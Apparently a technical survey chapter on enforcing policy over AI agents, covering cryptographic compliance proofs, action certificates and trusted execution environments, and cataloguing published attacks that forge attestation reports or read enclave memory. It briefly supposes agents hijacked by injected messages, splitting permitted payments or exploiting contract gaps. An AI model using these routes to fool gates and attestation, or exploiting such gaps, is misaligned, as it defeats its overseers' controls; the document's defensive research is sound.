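The Airlock needs the contract's state to run a call, but an outside auditor may have no right to see it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, outlines how an agent could prove that an action obeys a policy without revealing the private data. The first step is to translate the policy into arithmetic, so that a true statement has the value 0 and a false one is positive. The statement x = y becomes (x − y)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if they are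 all 0. "Or" becomes multiplication.

Suppose the approved accounts are numbers a and b, and the agent pays account p. The rule that p must be a or b turns into

(p − a)²(p − b)² = 0

Existing cryptographic methods can produce a short certificate that an equation like this holds. The auditor can check the certificate without repeating the calculation and, with a zero-knowledge method, without learning p. The guarantee is slightly weaker than a logical proof because it depends on the security of the cryptography. The auditor also needs separate assurance that p is the account the agent paid and that the policy was the right one.

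Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, protect privacy by delaying disclosure. Whoever relies on an AI system's answer first checks a proof that the answer complies with published rules, then puts a cryptographic commitment to the answer and the proof on a permanent ledger. The commitment hides both and prevents anyone from swapping them later. An auditor sees the proof only if there is an audit. In one demonstration, a tax calculation, they do not address whether the taxpayer's figures are true.

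### Checking the result before accepting it

When an action is reversible, a gate can let the agent work on a copy and then check the result. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype of this for a data lakehouse, a cloud system that stores a company's data and runs the programs that process it. An agent repairs a broken program on a branch that starts as a copy of the real data. A function written by the data's owner then checks the branch, and the changes enter the real data only if the branch passes.

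In Tagliabue and Greco's demonstration, an update to a software library had broken the program. Some models repaired it and others, such as GPT-5-mini, failed, but the failures did not damage the real data. The researchers present this as a test of feasibility and don't report success rates. In a later paper, *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025) argue that companies should solve this infrastructure problem before they trust agents with production data.

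The owner's function tests one result, so the agent supplies no proof, despite the paper's title. This test may be all the company needs for the sales script. Checking that no refund is missing from this month's output only requires comparing two files, which is much easier than proving that the script never deletes a refund. The company would have to repeat the comparison every month, but that takes little effort. The method doesn't work for the invoice, because a payment to a supplier can't be made on a branch.

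### Certificates that record permission

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses "proof" in a different sense, for a certificate that records what an agent did, who authorised it, who approved it and what evidence an investigator would need to replay the decision. The certificate has a common format for agents built on different companies' software. It also states whether the approval could have stopped the action, because some software reports actions only after they have happened.

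*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a stricter version. A gateway compares each action with a list of permitted operations, and the system adds a signed entry to a log. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. If the whole log passes a set of checks, the system issues a certificate. In a prototype, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of simultaneous tasks.

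These certificates help identify who is responsible after something goes wrong, and Rhodes and Kang's gateway can also block an unauthorised action. But the certificates prove nothing about what an authorised action will do. If an agent has permission to pay invoices and an injected message changes the account number, the log will correctly record that an authorised agent made an authorised payment. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent prompt injection and only limits a hijacked agent to what its contract permits.

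### Harm through permitted actions

A common objection to all these gates is that an agent can do harm without making a forbidden call. An agent that may pay up to €500 at a time can make fifty payments. One that may email short extracts from a confidential report can send the whole report in pieces.

One reply is to limit outcomes. If the contract limits total spending, the fifty payments stop before they exceed the budget. If it limits who may receive any part of a document, even the first extract must go to a permitted recipient. The theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues covers every possible sequence of calls, so the agent can't get around such a limit by splitting up an action or changing the order. This improves on rules that check each call separately, although a policy engine that keeps a history can do some of the same.

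The reply works only for outcomes that somebody thought to include. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent looking for the cheapest trip might well find this gap. They suggest having another AI system search a draft contract for bad outcomes it permits, much as altered programs can expose gaps in a specification for code.

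Some outcomes are also hard to measure. The travel contract represents "a hotel that suits the family" only as a rating from an AI model, and a hotel could write its description to get a high rating. The agent could then correctly prove that the rating is at least 7, and the family would still get a bad hotel. Testing the model on misleading descriptions beforehand would help, but it wouldn't give the same certainty as a proof.

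Harm that depends on how people react, such as what a reader does after receiving an email, is even harder to rule out. If the model of the email tool included everything a reader might do, some of those possibilities would break the contract, and the agent could never prove that an email was safe to send. Ending the model at delivery allows the agent to send emails, but the proof then doesn't cover what happens next. Limits on outcomes therefore work best where software controls most of the consequences, as with budgets, bookings and access to files.

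A contract also protects only the interests written into it. Two companies could use one to make their agents keep to an agreement that harms their customers, and the Airlock would enforce it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need outside approval or disclosure, but they leave open who would decide which ones.

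## How trusted execution environments identify the program they run

The gates that check tool calls are programs, and whoever operates the machine could replace one with a version that approves everything. A TEE lets an outsider detect the substitution and withhold whatever the program needs to act, such as a payment key, but it doesn't stop the operator from running the replacement.

### From loading a program to releasing a secret

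Normally, lower-level software on a machine, such as the hypervisor or the operating system, can read and change everything above it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a TEE blocks this access. In current server TEEs, the processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never hold, though the operator can still switch the program off.

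As the program loads, the hardware hashes it to produce the measurement. A large system loads in stages, and each stage has to measure the next before handing over control. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a 2023 description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, give the example of a device whose read-only startup code measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter the record about itself. A common way to ensure this is to keep a running value m in a protected register and allow only one kind of update:

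m ← H(m ‖ H(c))

Here H is the hash function, c is the next piece of software and ‖ means "joined to". Software can add to the record, but it can't set m to a value of its choice, so a malicious kernel can't erase the evidence that it was loaded.

The program then requests an attestation report. The hardware fills in the measurement and its own firmware version, and signs the report with a key it holds. The program can add its own data, usually a random number that the verifier has just sent, which shows that the report is new, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.

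To confirm that the report came from genuine hardware, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker's root key, which it already has. It then checks that the firmware has the required security fixes, that the random number is correct, and that the measurement is on its list of expected values. If the program also uses a protected GPU, the verifier needs a second report from the GPU.

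If everything matches, the owner of the secret encrypts it with the public key from the report and sends it. The operator carries the messages, so if the secret were not encrypted with that key, the operator could pass along a genuine report from the approved program and read the secret sent in reply.

### A payment key that only one build can use

Suppose the company keeps the key to its bank account in a key service. The company has approved one build of a small payment program, which checks the payee and the monthly total before it pays. The expected measurement of that build is 5b2e…c417 (an invented value, shortened here).

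| Who asks for the key | Measurement in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approved payment program | 5b2e…c417 | Key released |
| The same program with the payee check removed | e90a…3f6d | Refused |
| A payment script the agent wrote itself | No report | Refused |
| The approved program on a processor without the latest security fix | 5b2e…c417 | Refused |

Removing the payee check changes only a few bytes, but the new hash does not resemble the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash.

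The agent can ask the payment program to pay an invoice, but it can't bypass the program's rules by writing its own payment script, because the script would have no key. This helps meet Anderson's requirement that every action go through the check. But it works only if the agent has no other way to pay and can't edit the key service's list of approved measurements, since anyone who can edit that list can approve any program.

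Cloud customers can already set up a gate of this kind. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes one for Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments built on Amazon's own technology. The customer writes the expected measurements into the policy for an encryption key, and the key service does not decrypt anything if the measurements differ or the request lacks an attestation document. The policy can also limit which of the customer's machines can send requests. AWS encrypts any data the service releases so that only the enclave can read it.

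Every legitimate update also changes the hash. The company has to approve the new measurement before the updated program can pay anyone. It should remove the old measurement if the old build had a flaw. A program that has already received the key may still have it, so the company may also need to change the key.

### What each type of TEE encloses

Intel's SGX isolates part of an application, called an enclave, and leaves the operating system outside. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but ordinary programs constantly make requests to the operating system to open files and send data. Developers therefore often add a library operating system, a thin layer inside the enclave that handles these requests or passes them on safely. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models this way in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found that incomplete support for a request could slow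 the program considerably.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine. Existing software runs with few changes, but the owner has to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use than SGX, although users had to set up protections such as disk encryption themselves.

| TEE | What it encloses | Main limits for AI |
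|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | Limited protected memory; switching in and out is slow |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Little separation between programs inside |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Two protected machines can't share confidential memory |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the main system, mostly on phones and embedded devices | Fixed division; suits small models |
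| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Newer; mainly research prototypes |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Programs and data on the GPU | Needs a TEE on the main processor; links between GPUs are unprotected |

Most of these comparisons come from Forough and colleagues, who conclude that no single type of TEE is best for agents. They conclude that SGX suits small, sensitive components, while TDX and SEV-SNP suit complete agent services. None of the processor TEEs protects data on a separate server GPU, where large models usually run. A confidential GPU adds this protection by encrypting the data it exchanges with the processor's TEE. Chrapek and colleagues report that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory chips, but that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links between GPUs.

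All these designs require trust in the chip maker. Allen and colleagues point out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could produce valid attestation reports for a fake TEE, and nothing in the protocol would reveal it. Customers also rely on the cloud provider to keep people equipped for physical attacks away from the machines, because current server TEEs defend mainly against software attacks. Some recent systems add evidence that the processor is registered and located in a secured data centre.

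### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the approved program is running, with any bugs it had when the company approved it. A proof about machine code, like the one for the xv6 operating system, could rule out some of those bugs, because it is about the same bytes that the hardware measures.

The program may also receive false inputs. Allen and colleagues describe Town Crier, a system in which a program inside a TEE fetches data from a website and returns an attested answer. The recipient can confirm which website the data came from, but not that the data is true.

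Forough and colleagues warn that an operator may be able to return a TEE to an earlier saved state. Suppose the payment program keeps the month's total in its own storage. If the operator restored last week's state, the program's measurement would still be correct but its total would be out of date, and it could approve payments beyond the budget. To prevent this, the program needs a record outside the operator's control, such as a counter that can only go up.

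### Reproducible builds and public logs

The company in the example knew which hash to expect because it had built the program. A customer of another company's AI service did not build the program and can't tell from the hash alone which program is running. Forough and colleagues note that attestation is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it.

A reproducible build connects the hash to source code that people can read. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may include the time or a folder name, or process files in a different order. If the developers remove these differences, anyone can compile the published source with the same tools and compare the hash with the attested one. A match shows that the service runs that source. Somebody still has to read the source, and a compromised compiler could add the same hidden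 code to everyone's copy.

A provider could also publish one program and run another for a few selected users. A transparency log, which is a public list of released measurements, makes this harder to hide. The provider can add entries to the log but can't remove any unnoticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole list. Proving that one entry is in a list of a million takes about 20 hashes. The user's device refuses to send data to a server whose measurement isn't in the log, so even a build made for one user would have to be listed publicly.

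Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works this way. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, using servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurement of each production release in a public log, and the phone encrypts its request only for servers running a logged release. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but it has released source code for only some components, so researchers must study much of the system in compiled form. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a harmful release could handle requests before any outsider had examined it, although the log would preserve the evidence.

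### The cost of running a language model

Allen and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential mode at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing at 70 billion. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, reported matching figures in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). On one H100, the smaller model slowed from 132.4 to 123.3 tokens (pieces of words) a second, or 6.85%.

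The result for the larger model is less useful than it looks, because the setup was so slow that the time spent on encryption hardly shows. To fit the model onto one GPU, Zhu and colleagues compressed its parameters to four bits each, and it then produced only 2.5 tokens a second with or without protection. They give about six tokens a second as the minimum for comfortable reading. On the faster H200, the same model lost 2.3%.

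Later benchmarks cover more realistic conditions. Chrapek and colleagues, with support from Intel, ran Llama 2 on Intel processors and an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a rented Google machine under a steady stream of requests. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched between several models. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested up to eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

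| Benchmark | Hardware | Model and workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, SGX | Llama 2, 7 billion | 5–6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2, 7 billion | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion, 5 requests a second | 17% |
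| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% |

All the losses are percentages of normal speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower, confidential speed, so they report 17.7% and 21.1%. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that unprotected throughput was 45–70% higher than protected throughput.

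In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed, but communication between the CPU and the GPU is slower. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to start a calculation took about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 of these instructions for each step of generating text. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of the delay.

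The standard software in the table lost speed for a related reason. It normally copies out one token while the GPU starts on the next, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for each copy to finish. With a patch, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 typically lost about 1% of its speed, and 6.5% at worst. A company that measures a large loss may be able to fix it by changing its software.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that larger models lose less performance, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite. One possible explanation is that Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it does less computation than its size suggests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on an H200 fell as batches and inputs grew, which supports the idea that the amount of computation matters.

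Encryption may slow agents more than chatbots. Agents often read long documents and then write a short tool call. When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the input, so the relative slowdown is greater when the output is short. In the eight-GPU tests, the performance loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and a few per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens. Switching models is also slow, because the encrypted connection from the processor to the GPU is 15 to 19 times slower than the normal one, but this hardly affects a model that stays loaded.

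Running a model entirely on a protected processor avoids that connection. Chrapek and colleagues found that this could be cheaper for small jobs, for which a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token, but the advantage disappeared with large batches or long inputs. When a model was split across two processors, they reported an overhead of 12–24% with TDX and up to 230% with SGX, whose drivers could place all the data in one processor's memory. The SGX figure must mean extra time per token, because speed can't fall by more than 100%.

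### Training on several GPUs

Training requires much more communication, because the GPUs must repeatedly combine their results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted the encryption steps for a common method in which the GPUs pass data around a ring. With n GPUs and k exchanges in each round of training, the number of encryption and decryption operations is

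4k(n − 1)

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Training it took 41.6 times as long with encryption, and the average slowdown across six models was 8.7 times. Combining the data into fewer, larger exchanges reduced GPT-2 XL's slowdown to about three times.

Lee and colleagues had to simulate the protection because NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary drivers. They wrote their own encryption software for the GPUs and checked it against real hardware, but only on a single GPU, so the check didn't cover the links between GPUs.

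The slowdown measured on real B200s is far lower. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight of them, and each step took 13% longer in confidential mode. The increase was 11% for a model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters at a time, and 24% when they trained the first model with less precise, 8-bit numbers. The models and training methods differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the B200's built-in encryption probably accounts for much of the difference. These tests used a single machine. Training across several machines would also require sending encrypted data through their main processors, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this would add.

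## How trusted execution environments have been broken

Researchers have broken the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, some of them several times. Some attacks expose or change the data inside a TEE. Others produce a valid attestation report for software that isn't running. Forged reports are worse for a gate, because a remote verifier has no other evidence of what software is running.

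Suppose the operator in the payment example has stolen the key that signs a machine's reports. The operator runs a version of the program without the payee check, writes the approved measurement into a report, signs it with the stolen key and receives the payment key. Shortening the list of approved measurements doesn't help, because the operator can copy any measurement that remains on it.

An attacker can deceive many customers with a single stolen key. Each Intel server has its own signing key, so stealing one doesn't reveal the others. But Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* explains that a verifier can't tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key. A service that accepts any genuine Intel processor will therefore accept forgeries signed with the key of one compromised machine, wherever that machine is.

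### Leaks through shared parts of the processor

Programs on the same processor share parts such as caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. A program can leave traces there that reveal its secrets to another program. Foreshadow, published in 2018, read data from inside SGX enclaves this way, including the keys that Intel's enclave used to sign attestation reports. The attacker had to run software on the machine but didn't need physical access to it. Intel responded with new microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a processor.

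Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe several later attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that exploit other leaks. In these attacks, a hypervisor learns secrets from the processor's performance counters or by watching encrypted memory change. AMD's newer processors have features to block both methods. One of these, ciphertext hiding, stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

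In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall, an attack on AMD's server processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that an attacker who controls the hypervisor can read some of a protected virtual machine's saved state. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose kernel they had altered to make the key easier to catch, although they say a real attacker could succeed without this change. Skyfall also exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a related group of flaws from July 2025.

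Chip makers leave some leaks unfixed. The TDXRay framework traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses, and the pattern can depend on secret data. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD classes such techniques as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Cryptographers regularly write small routines this way, but it is much harder to do for a large program that wasn't designed for it.

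### Induced faults

An attacker can also make a processor malfunction. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues used voltage disturbances to make AMD's security processor accept unauthorised firmware. This small, separate processor signs attestation reports, and the attack exposed signing secrets on three generations of server chips. The attacker had to open the server's case, so the attack falls outside AMD's threat model, the list of attackers that a product is supposed to withstand.

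The CacheWarp attack required only control of the hypervisor. Shen and Qin explain that it exploited a faulty processor instruction to return part of a virtual machine's state to an earlier value. This broke the guarantee of integrity, which is that nobody outside can change what the protected program does. AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update.

### Flaws in firmware

SEV-SNP depends on a table that records who owns each page of memory and who may use it. The security processor sets up this table when the server starts. Three attacks involving ETH Zurich researchers interfered with the table in just over a year: RMPocalypse, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in October 2025; Fabricked, in April 2026; and Mior, in November 2026.

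The Fabricked attack requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, but not physical access. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde report in *FABRICKED* that it lets an attacker read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. They confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 processors, and AMD released fixes for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

Mior also needs an attached device, such as a graphics card. In tests on one Zen 5 processor, it gave the researchers access to protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding switched on. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The security processor then signed a report containing the false measurement, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it.

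A cloud operator normally controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, and AMD's threat model treats both as potentially hostile. Fabricked and Mior therefore defeated protections that AMD claimed to provide.

Shen and Qin's own attack did more lasting damage. AMD wanted to prevent an operator from installing old, flawed firmware and claiming to run the latest version. Each chip therefore has a secret root seed, which we can call k(255), and computes a chain of further secrets from it with a hash function H:

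k(v − 1) = H(k(v))

In simplified form, firmware with security version v gets a signing key made from a secret, k(v). Anyone who knows k(v) can hash it to get the secrets for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get newer ones. If an attacker breaks version 5, a verifier that requires version 6 is still safe.

Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. With the seed, the attacker can compute the key for every firmware version, so accepting only the latest version no longer protects the verifier. A firmware update can't restore the guarantee, because the new key comes from the same seed.

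AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw dates from 2021, and AMD addressed it by letting customers detect old firmware through attestation. The reply isn't very convincing, since the stolen seed makes old firmware look new. A cautious verifier could refuse all reports from Milan processors.

### Tapping and altering memory traffic

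A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, so TEEs encrypt the data sent to it. The original SGX on personal computers also checked that nobody had altered the memory or put back old contents, but it could protect only a small amount. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that chip makers gave up some protections to raise this limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte on servers.

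The newer encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and may eventually work out what they are. The encryption also lacks freshness, which means that old data still decrypts correctly and the processor can't detect that it isn't the latest value.

Four recent attacks exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. In each, the attacker also controlled the server's system software.

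| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory; honest SEV-SNP reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel attestation keys and of keys inside AMD virtual machines |
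| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Integrity of protected memory; secrecy and honest reports on TDX |

WireTap only observed memory traffic, while Battering RAM also interfered with it. Both worked on DDR4 memory, but within weeks TEE.fail showed that newer servers with DDR5 were also vulnerable. Earlier researchers had estimated that observing memory traffic would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and say that a hobbyist could do the same.

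The researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", the status a careful verifier looks for. These keys let them sign SGX or TDX reports for software that had no TEE protection. They also tested real services, including BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. A dishonest operator there could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. On Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data private, they obtained the network's master key by reading one machine's enclave directly, so protecting only the attestation key would not have been enough.

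On AMD processors, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine. The attack worked even though the OpenSSL code was constant-time and ciphertext hiding was on, because neither defence helps against someone who can monitor the wires to memory.

No firmware update can fix this on existing processors because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that microcode can't change the memory encryption. Programs can disguise repeated values themselves, but The Hacker News reported that this is likely to take considerable resources. It also reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

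In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited the lack of freshness protection with an interposer that makes a server lose selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. An attacker can install the interposer in a single visit of a few minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. On TDX, the researchers read a victim's memory and gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one.

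TDX has an optional, stronger mode that would have protected the victim's memory, but the false measurement worked even in that mode. A dishonest operator needs only the false measurement to get past a gate, because it lets them run their own program under an approved name.

### Borrowed GPU reports and diverted connections

Chuang and colleagues also used TEE.fail to defeat attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, without having to break into a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is running in confidential mode. The customer relies on the processor's report to know that the software using that GPU is approved and runs on the same machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers describing the confidential virtual machine as the "trust anchor" for GPU attestation.

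With a forged processor report, they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model service without any TEE protection, and it passed both checks. Some systems tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), for example, describes putting the GPU's report inside the processor's signed report. This stops an attacker from simply swapping in another GPU's report, but anyone with a stolen processor key could presumably sign a combined report that includes one from somebody else's GPU.

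Attackers can also substitute one machine for another by diverting a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for web connections. In the attack, the client verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one, because the protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is. Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

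### How long repairs take

| Failure | Reported to the vendor | First repair | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| Skyfall | Not stated | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mior | Not stated | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Milan root seed | April 2026 | None | May 2026 |
| Battering RAM | Not stated | None possible by update | 2025 |
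| TEE.fail | Not stated | None planned by AMD; no microcode fix from Intel | October 2025 |

AMD had fixes for Fabricked on its main server processors by mid-December 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported, and disclosed the flaw publicly four months after that. These dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026).

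The chip maker's fix then has to reach the servers. AMD planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November 2026 and for Mior in December. Mior became public before its firmware was due. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a survey of SGX attacks, tracked six vulnerabilities and found that hardware vendors took almost two months to release updates. Some products got updates before the flaw became public, while others waited several months. Operators then had to install the updates.

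Attestation lets a customer check whether a machine's firmware has been repaired, and AMD's notice about Fabricked lists the minimum version that a repaired machine should report. But a verifier that requires that version immediately also rejects machines whose honest operators are still waiting for the update.

On AMD processors, a firmware update with a higher security version also brings a new signing key, so a leaked key becomes useless once verifiers require the new version. This remedy doesn't work for Milan chips whose root seed has leaked. Intel and AMD announced no replacement keys in their TEE.fail notices, and new keys on the same hardware would be open to the same attack.

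Attestation also depends on secure digital signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect attestation.

### When physical access matters

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both responded to the TEE.fail attack by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD doesn't apply this rule strictly. In November 2025 it began releasing fixes, as an extra precaution, for another physical attack, this one on its security processor, which it disclosed in August 2026 in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026).

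Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Whether he is right depends on who has physical possession of the machine.

The vendors' position is fairly reasonable for a customer of a well-guarded cloud. The customer mostly worries about hackers who take over the hypervisor, or a rogue administrator working remotely, and neither can install an interposer. A smaller risk remains from the threats that De Meulemeester and colleagues list: technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to cooperate.

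The customer also has to check that the report came from that cloud, because guards around a data centre don't stop someone from signing a report with a key taken from a processor at home. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that several blockchain projects were adopting. One is to verify that the processor is in a secure data centre, and the other is to accept reports only from specific processors known to be in safe places.

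Some customers trust the cloud provider with more than physical security. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* concluded that a timing attack on TDX didn't directly affect Flashbots' products, because the company trusts its cloud providers not to do anything malicious through the hypervisor. A customer who assumes this is no longer using the TEE as protection against the provider, though that may be a sensible business decision.

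The vendors' position is little help to someone checking an operator who owns the machine, because the owner can open the case at leisure and unobserved. Many blockchain networks have this problem, since they let any computer join from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation report. The same problem arises when an AI company runs a gate on its own servers and wants to prove this to an outsider. A valid report means that the company either is running the approved gate or has spent up to $1,000 on equipment to deceive the outsider. How far to trust the report therefore depends on what the company would gain by cheating.

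A list of approved processors helps only if someone other than the owner guards the processors. The owner could move the servers to an independent data centre, or let inspectors seal them and return to check the seals. Either way, the outsider would have to trust the guards or inspectors as well as the chip maker.

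## AI agents inside trusted execution environments

The payment program in the earlier example was easy to attest because it was one fixed file. An agent has many parts, often from different companies, and some of them change with every task. Even on hardware that nobody has broken, an attestation report can cover only some of these parts.

| Part of the agent | Can a TEE measure it? | What a matching hash leaves open |
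|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating code (the harness) | Yes, as it loads | Bugs in the approved version |
| Model | Yes, if it runs on the protected machine | How it will react to a particular text |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Yes, as it loads | Whether the model follows it |
| Memory | Only as it stands at one moment | Whether the entries are true |
| Scripts the agent writes | Only after it has written them | Whether anyone would have approved them |
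| Tools on other machines | Only if those machines have TEEs too | Whether their results are true |
| Banks, websites and other outside services | Usually not | Nearly everything |

A hash also reveals less about an agent's behaviour than about an ordinary program's. A payment program's code determines what it does with an invoice. An agent's model chooses the next action after reading the invoice, so one sentence in the invoice can change the outcome as much as a change to the code could. Forough and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between agents and ordinary cloud services.

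### How much to enclose

The survey by Forough and colleagues compares seven systems in detail. Three protect a model that answers single requests, but mostly don't protect memory or tool calls. One of the three, TEESlice, keeps only the most sensitive layers of the model inside the TEE and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU. Partial protection is faster but can leak the model's weights. The survey cites an attack that exposed the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes by exploiting a common shortcut in such designs, the reuse of precomputed secret values.

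The other four systems deal with agents directly. AttestMCP adds attestation to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools. CAEC lets agents in separate TEEs share memory. BlockA2A records agents' actions on a blockchain, and Omega runs whole agents. According to the survey, only Omega and AttestMCP directly protect tool calls from tampering, and none of the seven fully ensures that messages and stored data are up to date. No deployed system protected the searchable document stores that many agents use as long-term memory.

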